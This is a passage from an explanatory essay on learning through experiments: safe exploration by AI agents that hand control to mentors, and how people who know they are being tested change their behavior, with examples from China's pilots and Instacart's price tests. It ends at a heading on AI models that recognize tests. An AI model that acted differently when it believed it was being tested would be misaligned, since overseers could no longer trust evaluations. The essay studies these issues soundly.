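Either loss can occur without the other. If a probe bursts a pipe in the heated room, the repair costs money, but the controller can keep studying the room. A platform that gives every country a new feed may harm nobody, but it leaves no unexposed countries for a later study of how the feed affected politics. Switching the feed off wouldn't make any country unexposed again, because the feed's effects could persist, as they did on X.

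Suppose a government has never applied its policy in four of its 40 regions, and now extends it to them permanently, one at a time. Each extension makes comparisons less precise, and after the fourth there is no untouched region left to compare with. If comparisons with those regions could have settled ten future decisions like the one above, each worth 5 more with information, the government loses 50 in value by extending the policy to all four, even if the policy does no damage in any of them.

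Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle of paying a premium to preserve the status quo while new information comes in. For untouched regions, the premium is the benefit they forgo by not having the policy. It is hard to decide how much benefit to give up, because the government doesn't yet know what questions it will want to answer. It also can't replenish the stock of untouched regions as it would an ordinary exploration budget, since a trial in one may spoil it for later comparisons.

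### Staying within known limits

The simplest way to avoid permanent harm is to run only small, reversible trials, or to test in a simulation if an accurate one exists. Some methods limit an agent to actions that will probably allow it to return to its current state. The agent must already know which actions those are. It must also know that a small trial will stay small, which may not be true if the trial releases an organism that reproduces. Plaut, Zhu and Russell mention a proposal to learn reversibility from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, there is probably no way back from the second to the first. But the agent can learn this only from records in which something has already moved from the first state to the second.

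Other methods allow risky experiments within a known safety margin. Suppose a factory's emissions may average 100 units a day, its usual process emits 90, and no possible process emits more than 190. The operator can then try any process on a tenth of the days and stay within the limit. To do this, the operator has to know the limit, the margin the usual process leaves, and the most that any experiment could emit.

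*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) drops the assumption that damage has a limit. In each period, the agent sees a new situation and either acts or abstains. Abstaining is always safe, but the agent learns nothing from it. The agent also knows that acting has good results in familiar situations, and that results can worsen only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

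Acting even once without regard to the situation can then have an infinite expected loss. Suppose the loss equals the distance from familiar situations, and distances of 2, 4, 8 and so on have probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible distances adds 1 to the expected loss. Liaw and Plaut's method acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and its average regret per period falls to zero for any fixed distribution of situations. But they prove that no method can guarantee this if every situation is far from familiar ones. Many controllers also have no safe way to abstain, since even switching off can do harm, as with heating during a frost.

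### Asking a mentor

An agent that doesn't know what is safe may be able to ask someone who does. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor take over, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, the guarantee covers only the safety of Mentee's exploration, so Mentee could still cause a disaster while taking the actions it estimates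 are best.

Avoiding disaster altogether is harder, because small risks add up. An agent that is 99.99% safe in each period has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 periods. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in general, an agent that asks for help more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. They also give a method that avoids this if the agent knows a simple enough class of policies that includes the mentor's, and if the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations. Before taking an action, the agent compares its situation with those in which it has seen the mentor take that action, and asks for help if the difference is too large. As the run gets longer, the share of periods in which it asks for help and its total extra risk of catastrophe both tend to zero.

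Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend this method to agents that also have to earn high rewards. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of periods and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million periods with one feature, but more than 530,000 with ten. The agent must also observe everything relevant and measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues note that reliably recognizing unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem.

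*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead makes the agent averse to novelty. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it assigns some probability to rewards as low as −L. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent usually gets 0.9. A new plan can add at most 0.1, while a 1% chance of −1,000 would lower the expected reward by about 10, so the agent keeps to familiar plans. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn.

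Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that the agent won't cause an event with a short enough description unless a mentor has caused it before. But the agent takes a long time to become independent. If it discounts the future by 1% per period, the schedule in their theorem implies that mentors are in control at least 70% of the time after a million periods, and still about a quarter of the time after a billion.

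The agent doesn't have to know what is dangerous, as long as its mentors do. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents, who let a child explore where it might break an arm but not its neck. Parents can do this because they know a lot about the world their child is exploring. But a controller more capable than everyone around it may consider actions that no available mentor understands. If a mentor approves such an action without knowing what it will do, the first trial is as dangerous as if the controller had never asked.

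## Why people who expect to be tested may change their behavior

Even a harmless, reversible probe can mislead a controller if the people being tested know how their answers will be used. Suppose a buyer values a good at 10 and expects to need it twice. The seller first tests a price of 8, then charges 10 the second time if the buyer accepted, or 5 if the buyer refused. Accepting gains the buyer 2 now and nothing later, while refusing gains nothing now and 5 later. The buyer therefore does better by refusing if they value a later gain at more than 0.4 times an equal gain now. The seller then wrongly concludes that the buyer values the good at less than 8.

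Choosing the test price at random wouldn't help. It guarantees that the price doesn't depend on the buyer's circumstances, but the buyer's answer still depends on how the seller will use it. Closer observation wouldn't help either, because the buyer really does refuse the offer, whereas a taxpayer who conceals income is hiding something that happened.

### The ratchet effect

If a factory in a centrally planned economy did well, the planners demanded more from it the next year, so managers held back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner who doesn't know how productive a factory is and can't promise to ignore what they learn.

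Suppose that making y units costs an unproductive factory y²/2 and a productive one y²/4. The planner pays 1 per unit, minus a fixed charge of 0.5. The unproductive factory makes 1 unit and breaks even. The productive factory could make 2 units and earn 0.5, or imitate the unproductive one by making 1 unit and earn 0.25. If it makes 2 units, the planner learns that it is productive and raises the fixed charge until next year's profit is zero. If it makes 1 unit and the planner takes it for an unproductive factory, it can earn 0.5 next year. Imitation therefore loses the factory 0.25 this year and gains it 0.5 next year, which is worthwhile if it values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's.

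A planner can get a productive factory to be honest by raising the first-year bonus, because the factory then loses more money by holding back. Under the formula in the 1983 version of Freixas and colleagues' paper, a factory that values both years equally needs a bonus of about 1.41 per unit to be honest. If a unit is worth only 1 to the planner, that bonus may cost more than the information is worth, and the planner may do better to leave some or all productive factories unidentified. Tirole and Laffont (1988) found that when ability can take any value in a range, no first-period scheme makes every agent reveal it.

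### Patient buyers and slow learners

A modern version of the problem arises in online advertising, where the same advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day from the same exchange. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, consider a seller who uses a standard learning algorithm to set prices. If a buyer accepts only very low prices, higher prices bring in nothing, so the algorithm lowers the price, and it does so sooner the better it learns.

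The seller has no regret by the usual measure, because no other fixed price would have earned more from a buyer who behaves this way. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. They prove that when the good is worth between 0 and 1, any pricing algorithm has strategic regret of at least T_γ/12 against some buyer, where T_γ, the buyer's horizon, is the sum of the weights the buyer gives to each period.

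If a buyer discounts the future by 1% per period, the horizon is about 100 however long the relationship lasts, and the bound is only about 8. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, the horizon equals the number of periods, so the seller can lose at least a twelfth of the good's maximum value in every period. The seller's loss then grows in proportion to time, so the square-root law for regret no longer applies.

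The seller can still get honest answers from a patient buyer by drawing every price at random and never adjusting the lottery. The buyer then has no reason to lie, and the seller soon learns what the buyer is willing to pay. But as soon as the seller starts to use this knowledge, the buyer gains a reason to lie.

Impatient buyers are easier to learn from. One method by Amin and colleagues tests each price for long enough that a buyer who lies must forgo many purchases, so the tests both improve the estimate and discourage lying. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) presents an algorithm that improves on another of Amin and colleagues' methods and comes within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible regret, but it also requires buyers who discount the future.

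A controller that learns from people's responses can also deliberately wait before using them. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, imagine a third party that withholds each response from the controller for D periods. If people value each period at γ times the one before, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, they will give up at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) now to mislead the controller. Keeping this limit below 0.01 takes a delay of 66 periods if γ is 0.9, but 917 if γ is 0.99.

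In the example with two purchases, suppose the buyer values each period at 80% of the one before. If the second sale comes five periods after the test, the gain from refusing is worth 5 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.6, less than the 2 from buying. For pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues get regret of order √T + T_γ, apart from logarithmic factors. The delay accounts for the T_γ term, which adds a fixed amount to the regret without changing its long-run rate. Delay is a more serious drawback in a system that keeps changing, because an answer may be out of date by the time the controller can use it.

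*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that an opponent who plans ahead can do better against some common learning algorithms than by committing to any single strategy. An algorithm avoids this if it has low swap regret, meaning that it couldn't have gained much by consistently replacing one of its actions with another. The paper extends this protection to learners with a limited budget, such as automated bidders. But a buyer can still gain against a protected learner by committing to refuse high prices.

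### One person among millions

One could reply that most experiments involve too many people for any one of them to sway the result. If a seller sets one price for a million buyers based on their average response, one buyer's refusal might lower the later price by 5 millionths, and no buyer would give up 2 for that. Unless buyers coordinate, the incentive to lie nearly disappears.

*Rational expectations and the paradox of policy-relevant natural experiments* (Chemla and Hennessy, 2020) shows that people's responses to an experiment can be unreliable even when they can't influence the policy, because they may still act on what they expect it to be. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine, for example, cares about taxes over the machine's whole life, including the years after a tax experiment ends.

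In their example, a government cuts the corporate tax rate from 34% to 21% as an experiment that lasts 6.7 years on average. Each of two industries has a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly its investment responds to the cut, which only its own firms know. Before the results are in, every value is equally likely. If the experiment shows that the average of the two numbers is at least 0.5, the government makes the cut permanent. Otherwise it raises the rate to 40.5%.

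Firms in an industry with a responsiveness of 0.4 know that the cut will last only if the other industry's responsiveness is at least 0.6, which has a 40% chance. They therefore expect a long-term rate of 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 40.5%, or 32.7%, and invest less than they would if the cut were sure to last. An analyst who assumes that firms regard the cut as permanent will estimate their responsiveness at about 0.2, roughly half the true value.

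The response can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the tax rate starts at 27.5% instead of 34%. The experiment now offers a smaller temporary cut, but its start also brings the final decision closer, and that decision could set the rate at 40.5%. By Chemla and Hennessy's formula, every industry with a responsiveness below one third invests less in response to the tax cut.

The evidence is free of this bias only if the government can't or won't use it. Chemla and Hennessy call this a paradox, because the experiments that matter most for policy also produce the most biased results. They expect the bias to be small if people discount the future heavily, if the decision is far off, or if the results will hardly change the policy.

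A randomized comparison group sometimes solves the problem. If half the firms get a rate of 21% and the other half 40.5%, both halves have the same expectations about later policy. If investment rises in a straight line with the value of a machine, those expectations change both groups' investment by the same amount, so comparing the groups removes their effect. Chemla and Hennessy show that otherwise the effect generally remains. In one example with a strongly curved response, an analyst estimates a responsiveness of about 0.4 when the true value is 0.6. In another, firms pay 5 for a unit of capital but can resell it for only 4.25. If their responsiveness is between 0.4 and 0.6, neither group buys or sells capital, so the comparison shows no effect.

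All this assumes that firms are very well informed. Few people who see a new button on a website wonder what the company will do with the test results. Chemla and Hennessy concede that critics may find their firms too sophisticated, but reply that this objection will weaken as governments base policy on experiments more systematically. They also note that less rational people might overreact to an experiment as easily as underreact. Their argument is most convincing for decisions with long-lasting consequences, such as building a factory, choosing a career or taking out a mortgage.

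### Temporary treatments and permanent policies

Even when expectations cancel out, the comparison measures the effect of a temporary difference. In Chemla and Hennessy's model, the effect of a temporary tax difference on a machine's value, as a share of the effect of a permanent one, is

(r + δ)/(r + δ + λ),

where r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which machines wear out and λ is one over the expected length of the experiment in years. With r at 5% and δ at 10%, an experiment expected to last 6.7 years has half the effect of a permanent change, and one expected to last a year has only 13%.

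Hennessy and Strebulaev (2020) find in *Beyond Random Assignment* that, under plausible assumptions, responses to unexpected temporary changes understate the effect they study by more than half. Temporary changes can also exaggerate an effect. Shoppers stock up when detergent is cheap for a week, but they wouldn't buy that much every week if the price stayed low.

Permanent changes can also mislead if people expected something else. Suppose firms expect taxes to fall by 10 points, and a lottery gives them a permanent cut of 2 points. The cut is smaller than they expected, so they invest less, and the tax cut appears to reduce investment. If taxes instead rise by 2 points, the firms react as if to a rise of 12. In the 2015 version of the paper, Hennessy and Strebulaev prove that random assignment gives the right answer in their model only if people expect the policy, on average, to stay where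 it is. They also show how to correct the estimates when people expect something else, but the analyst needs to know what people believe about how policy changes.

Those beliefs may change during a series of experiments. Hennessy (2017), in *Learning From Natural Policy Experiments When Agents Do Too*, shows that measured responses can drift even if the process behind the policy changes stays the same. After several short-lived tax cuts, for instance, firms may take the next one less seriously. *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* proposes a way to correct for expectations. The analyst assumes what people expect, estimates their responses, works out which policy to recommend, and revises the assumed expectations to match. The analyst repeats these steps until the recommendation and the expectations agree. This removes the bias if people reason as the model assumes.

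### When strategic responses help

Strategic behavior can also reveal cause and effect. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021) consider a university that scores applicants by their school grades and test results. Students from privileged backgrounds may do better at school and at university, so a simple regression mixes the effect of grades with that of background. But if the university varies its scoring rule at random, students will work harder on whatever counts for more, and the rule is unrelated to their backgrounds.

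Suppose a rule that gives grades more weight raises applicants' average school grade by 0.2 points and their later university grade by 0.1. If the rule affects university grades only through school grades, each extra point at school must add half a point at university. Economists call such a rule an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause.

Harris and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants based on real admissions data, in which test scores had no true effect on university grades. Ordinary regression wrongly found that 100 extra test points raised university grades by about 0.05 points, and more data didn't correct the error. The instrument method converged on the true effect of zero. It assumes that effects are linear and that students know the rule and respond to it rationally. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local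 Disclosure* (2026) also finds that modeling people's strategic responses gives accurate estimates of a new policy, but only if the model is right.

The applicants want a good score under the present rule and have no stake in the rule the university will adopt later, whereas the repeat buyer responds to the rule that the data will produce. A controller can therefore learn from strategic people most easily if each person is affected only by the rule already in force.

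*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives an example in which even deliberate manipulation of the data helps the controller because it happens to offset part of a bias in the controller's estimates, though a controller could hardly count on this.

### Hiding the test

People who don't know about a test can't react to how the controller will use it. A company can test its website's layout without telling visitors, but a government can't hide a tax cut from the firms it wants to influence. If everyone knows that a controller is constantly experimenting, it can hide only which of its actions are tests.

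That may be enough if tests are rare. Suppose the repeat buyer values both periods equally and thinks a price of 8 has a 10% chance of being a test. Refusing still costs 2, but its expected gain is now only 0.5, so the buyer accepts. The buyer does better by answering honestly as long as the chance of a test is below 40%. But the seller has to ignore the buyer's answers to all its other prices, because any price whose answer it uses is also a test.

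Concealing the rule can also make people's behavior harder to predict. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people who have to learn how to get a favorable decision sometimes choose the wrong tactic, and the decision-maker can keep making mistakes forever even if a perfect rule exists. Hints about the rule can have side effects too. In a music-recommendation experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants who learned that the system tracked their listening time also changed how they used the "like" button.

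A safer approach is to keep the test public but remove any reason to lie during it. The seller in *SALE* (2026) asks buyers for information about themselves but ignores it when setting prices during exploration, so buyers gain nothing by misreporting. The seller later uses these honest answers to correct for misreporting once prices depend on what buyers say. This should work well with buyers who come only once, but a buyer who expects to return may still want to misreport to get a lower price later.

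### Noise and rewards

A controller can also weaken the link between a person's answer and that person's later treatment. Suppose the seller charges 5 with a probability of 70% after a refusal and 30% after a purchase, and 10 otherwise. Refusing then raises the buyer's expected later gain from 1.5 to 3.5, which exactly offsets the 2 that refusing costs. With any more noise, the buyer does better by answering honestly, but even at this level the seller charges the wrong price 30% of the time. If the seller instead sets one price for a million buyers based on their average answer, each answer barely affects the price, so the seller removes the incentive to refuse at almost no cost.

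Neither method stops people from acting on the policy they expect. If a government added noise to the results of its tax experiment, firms would still invest according to the tax rate they thought likely. The noise would reduce the bias only to the extent that it made the government's decision depend less on the results, which would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

Another approach is to build incentives into the trial. *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) does this for treatments whose effect may depend on effort the experimenter can't see. Suppose a new seed adds 10 to the harvest of farmers who weed carefully and nothing for anyone else. If only a fifth of farmers trust the seed enough to weed carefully, an ordinary trial finds an average gain of 2. In a selective trial, farmers choose between a free ticket with a 30% chance of getting the seed and a ticket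 that costs a little but has a 70% chance. Farmers who trust the seed buy the second ticket, so comparing winners with losers within each group shows a gain of 10 for those who paid and zero for the rest.

This doesn't show whether the other farmers would benefit from weeding, because those who paid may have better land. To find out, the experimenter could also pay some farmers, chosen at random, to weed. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) uses a related design to learn which treatment people prefer. The design makes telling the truth each person's best choice, which can be done by giving people a slightly better chance of getting the treatment they name.

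Such designs reward effort or honesty within the trial, but they don't change what people expect to happen after it. Chemla and Hennessy point out that Chassang and colleagues leave later policy out of their model. A patient buyer or a productive factory would also need compensation for later losses caused by being honest.

### Can a dominant controller make a promise?

The controller can address those later losses by promising how it will use the answers. Suppose the repeat buyer values both periods equally and the seller promises to charge no more than 7 after a purchase. Buying at 8 and then at 7 gives the buyer a total gain of 5, the same as refusing, so a slightly lower price makes honest buying the better choice. The seller then earns almost 15, compared with 5 if the buyer refuses the test price. But once the buyer has paid 8, the seller can earn another 3 by breaking the promise and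 charging 10, so a buyer who foresees this will refuse the test price.

Freixas and colleagues show that a planner can't lose from being able to commit, because it could always commit to doing what it would have done anyway. They suggest several reasons why planners rarely commit in practice: people may not believe them, a successor may not feel bound, and a detailed long-term plan takes a lot of work to write and may have to allow for information that nobody has yet.

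Reputation can sometimes replace a formal commitment. The seller gains 3 by breaking its promise, but loses about 10 if the next buyer hears of it and refuses the test price. The promise is credible if the seller values money from the next buyer at more than about 0.3 times the same amount today. But this works only if people can detect a breach. They would notice a price of 10, but they might never know that their answers helped a model predict how much they would tolerate.

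A dominant controller's promises are harder to believe. In *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, Roland and Sekkat link a socialist state's inability to make credible promises to managers to its being their only employer. A sizable private sector helps make the state's promises credible because managers can work elsewhere. Similarly, if the repeat buyer could get the good elsewhere for 7, the seller would gain nothing by charging 10, and buyers would not need to trust it. A controller that takes over its last competitors removes this protection, so the people it tests have more reason to hide what they would accept.

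A dominant controller can try to limit its own power by having an independent body run the experiment, release only averages and destroy the individual records. This body would be much like the third party that Haghtalab and colleagues imagine. The arrangement protects individuals from later use of their own answers, as long as the controller can't overrule the body or collect the same data some other way. Participants in centrally run pilots like China's can't have that assurance.

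If the government in the tax example credibly promised to keep the 21% rate for 20 years whatever the results, firms could treat the cut as nearly permanent, and their response would be much closer to the one the government wanted to measure. But the government would then have to keep that rate for the full 20 years, even if the experiment showed within five that the cut was a mistake.

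## Measured changes in behavior under observation

People sometimes change their behavior when they know they are being studied, even if they have nothing to gain from the result. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where workers in the 1920s and 1930s seemed to produce more just because someone was studying them. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic Review of the Hawthorne Effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure it, nearly all from health research. Most found some effect, but the methods and results varied so much that the reviewers couldn't say how large it usually is or when to expect it.

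*The Hawthorne Effect and Energy Awareness* (Schwartz, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people use less electricity when they know they are being studied. Randomly chosen electricity customers received postcards saying that they were in a study of household electricity use. The postcards gave no advice and offered no reward, yet these customers used 2.7% less electricity than a control group. The difference disappeared once the postcards stopped. If a utility tested a new tariff on customers who knew about the test and compared them with customers who didn't, it could easily mistake a 2.7% drop for an effect of the tariff.

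Officials whose promotion depends on a trial have a much stronger reason to change what they do.

### Pilots in China

China's central government usually tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to apply it nationwide. In the working paper *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such experiments, which 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment lasted a little over two years and had about 19 sites. Just over half of the completed ones became national policy. The abstract of the journal version (Wang and Yang, 2025) gives no figures but reports the same three findings: most experiments used unusually favorable sites, local politicians made efforts during the experiments that they didn't repeat when the policy went national, and the central government didn't fully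 account for either.

The commission that coordinates China's national policies says that trial sites should be fairly representative. Wang and Yang checked this by comparing income per person in each experiment's sites with income elsewhere in the year before the trial. In 80.7% of experiments, the sites were richer on average. In about half, the sites differed from other places by more than chance would plausibly explain. The carbon trading pilot, for example, began in 2011 in five large cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country.

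Wang and Yang found that simple experiments were slightly more skewed toward rich places than complicated ones, even though a good reason to start with rich places could be that they are better at running complicated policies. Experiments were also more skewed when the government had no timetable for national rollout, which is when it presumably had most to learn. They then applied Banerjee and colleagues' model and found that fewer than 5% of the best designs favored rich sites more than slightly, even for an experimenter who trusted their own beliefs and ignored all skeptics.

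Politicians' careers explain more of the skew. Taking part in a successful experiment, but not a failed one, was associated with a 22.3% increase in a local politician's chance of promotion. City leaders with better promotion prospects joined more experiments. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, their ministry gave that province 28.8% more experiments. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the skew to motives like these.

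### Extra spending during trials

A government could remove the skew by choosing its sites at random, but local officials could still work harder than usual during the trial. Wang and Yang looked for this extra effort in county budgets.

Wang and Yang divided spending into six categories, matched each experiment to one of them, and used a triple-difference design, which compares changes over time, across categories and across counties. They did this because a trial county might also spend more if it were having a good year, or if the whole country were spending more on the area that the policy covers.

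Suppose a county tests a farming policy, and its spending on agriculture rises by 12% while its other spending rises by 5%. In counties without the trial, agricultural spending rises by 4% and other spending by 2%. The difference in growth is 7 percentage points in the trial county and 2 elsewhere, so the estimated effect of the trial is 5 percentage points. The estimate is right if this difference would have been the same in both places without the trial.

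In the real data, each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the matching category by about 5%. (The working paper gives "almost 5%" in one place and "more than 5%" in another.) The effect looks smaller as a share of the county's whole budget. The category's share, which averaged 17.4%, rose by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The effect was larger where local leaders had better promotion prospects. The trials therefore measured the combined effect of the policy and some extra money.

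When policies went national, Wang and Yang found no such increase in the counties that hadn't taken part in the trials. This evidence is weaker than the result for the trials themselves, because the design removes any change in a category that all counties share in the same year. It would therefore miss a rise in spending that occurred everywhere at once. The finding shows only that the new counties didn't raise their spending by more than the former trial sites did.

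### How far the center corrected for it

Distorted trials can still lead to good decisions if the observer knows about the distortion and corrects for it. Wang and Yang tested whether the central government made this correction by looking for events that could improve a trial site's results but were unrelated to the policy.

One such event is a windfall from land. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends on their supply of suitable land and on national interest rates. A change in interest rates therefore brings a windfall to some counties and very little to others, whatever policy they are testing. Wang and Yang used this as an instrument and report that doubling a trial county's land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. (Their estimate is per unit of log revenue, so if they used natural logarithms, a doubling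 would add about 2 points.) Their method assumes that the windfall affected the decision only by improving the county's results.

The other event is a change of local leader after the trial begins. When the new leader's career incentive was one standard deviation stronger than the old one's, the policy was 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of leader before the trial had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that places with frequent turnover simply tested better policies.

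Both results are hard to explain if the government corrected fully, but they don't show how much it corrected. A government that discounted nine tenths of a windfall would still be influenced by the remaining tenth.

Wang and Yang also compared policies' effects on economic growth during trials with their effects elsewhere after national rollout. The effects were 74% smaller after rollout, so a policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in its trial sites would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Some of this drop would probably have occurred even with typical sites and normal effort, because the government tends to roll out policies that did well in trials, and some of those did well by luck.

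The right correction differs from policy to policy, so a planner who divided every trial result by four would misjudge some of them. One reform let provinces deal directly with counties instead of going through the cities between them. More than 1,100 counties tried it between 2003 and 2013. The first sites were much richer than other counties in their provinces, while many of the later ones were poorer. The reform helped growth in richer counties and harmed it in poorer ones, and Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have canceled out if the whole country had adopted it. A decision based on the early sites would have missed this. The government kept adding sites for more than a decade and never made the reform national policy, so a long series of pilots may make up for unrepresentative early sites.

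### What the pilots achieved

Wang and Yang don't estimate how China would have done without any pilots. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann thinks the pilots were essential to China's reforms. In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008), he argues that they encouraged learning and growth in sectors where political elites could benefit from new private and international business. In his account, they largely failed to improve social services, which would have needed public pressure and strict enforcement by the central government.

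Some of the pilots' achievements were political. In *Experimentation under Hierarchy*, Heilmann describes how the government spent years adjusting bonuses and management structures in state-owned companies without changing their privileges. This was arguably wasteful, but it gave managers and officials practice with new methods and gradually weakened opposition to larger reforms. One of Heilmann's examples, which the Tokyo Foundation recounts, is bankruptcy law. Work on national rules began in 1983, and the resulting law on company bankruptcy dates from 2007. A pilot can be useful even if it gives a poor estimate of a policy's effect, though this is little help to a controller that needs the estimate.

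The career rewards that distorted the trials also gave officials a reason to try new policies. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) traced policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policy ideas came from local governments. When the politician who created a policy left office, its rate of adoption elsewhere fell by about 40%, which suggests that officials had been promoting their own policies.

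Before 2013, an official one standard deviation more innovative than average had about 8% better promotion prospects. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and officials instead gained by carrying out central orders quickly and thoroughly. Local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. The number of new national experiments fell by nearly half between 2013 and 2020, according to Wang and Yang, who attribute part of the decline to ministries taking direct control of their local offices.

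Luo and colleagues estimate that industrial policies from the center fit local industries 18% to 22% less well than other industrial policies did. For instance, some provinces with little wind built wind farms because the center required them to. Weakening the rewards for innovation may have led officials to run the remaining pilots more honestly, but it also left the center with fewer local ideas to test.

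### Objections to being in an experiment

Public opposition can stop an experiment before it produces any data. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied such opposition in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety precautions. The director could print the list on the doctors' badges, display it on posters, or randomly assign patients to one of the two methods and see which works better. People rated the experiment as less appropriate than either method on its own.

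Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) dispute this in *Critical Condition*. They find that people object to a company's experiment no more than they object to the worst policy in it. Average ratings can obscure this. Suppose half the public rates badges at 5 out of 5 and posters at 1, and the other half does the reverse. Both methods then average 3. If each person rates the experiment by the method they like less, the experiment averages 1, even though nobody objects to experimentation itself.

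Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) replied by asking the same people about both policies and the experiment, and reported the result in *Objecting to Experiments Even While Approving of the Policies or Treatments They Compare*. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) disagree in *Experiment Aversion Does Not Appear to Generalize*. Some people seem to object to experimentation itself, but how many probably depends a lot on the scenario.

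### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, a large US grocery delivery company, faced such objections in late 2025. It had bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers test prices, in 2022. The tests were meant to show retailers what customers would pay, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups asked 437 volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 items in their online baskets, at the same store and the same time, and to send in screenshots without buying anything. They ran five such tests, at three Safeway and two Target locations, and analyzed 193 of the submissions.

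*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) reports that 74% of the products had more than one price. A carton of eggs had five, from $3.99 to $4.79. The largest gap for any item was 23%, and the totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%. Shoppers at each store fell into four to eight groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices. Sometimes only the supposed original price differed. A box of crackers cost everyone $3.99 but was listed as reduced from $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

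The investigators projected that such differences could cost a household $1,200 a year, which Instacart called completely wrong. The company said it had assigned customers to groups randomly and briefly, and had shown some slightly higher prices than before and others slightly lower ones. If so, $1,200 is much too high for a typical household, because one that paid extra in one test would often pay less in another. Gardner and Gedye point out that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but with at least four price groups in a store, most will, even if the average price hasn't changed.

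The investigation also did not show that Instacart used personal data to set prices. Gardner and Gedye note that patents held by Instacart and Eversight mention purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that the patents use overly broad language to keep its options open. Whether prices depend on personal data matters for fairness and for what a retailer can learn, since prices based on a customer's history would be endogenous.

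The randomness of the prices did little to calm people. The investigators published their findings on December 9, and on December 22 Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform, saying it had fallen short of some customers' expectations. It told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test discounts and promotions. Retailers may also still charge different prices at different stores, so they could randomize by store instead of by customer, but they would get far fewer independent comparisons.

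Politicians also reacted quickly. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a ban on using personal data to set individual prices. New York's attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing under a state law that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data this way. In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. According to James (2026), *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, the order is part of a general study and doesn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

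Gallego's bill targets personal data, so it might leave purely random price tests legal. Kundu (2025) reports in *Instacart says it doesn't manipulate prices using AI* that Senator Chuck Schumer went further and asked the FTC to require a prominent on-screen label whenever a customer is in a price test. Labeling the tests would be more honest, but shoppers who saw the labels might hold out for a lower price, like the repeat buyer, or get annoyed and leave.

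The investigators also surveyed 2,240 US adults. Among those who had used Instacart in the past year, 72% didn't want it to charge people different prices for any reason. This fits the view of Mislavsky and colleagues fairly well, because every price test has a worse condition, in which people pay more than others for the same eggs.

### AI models that recognize tests

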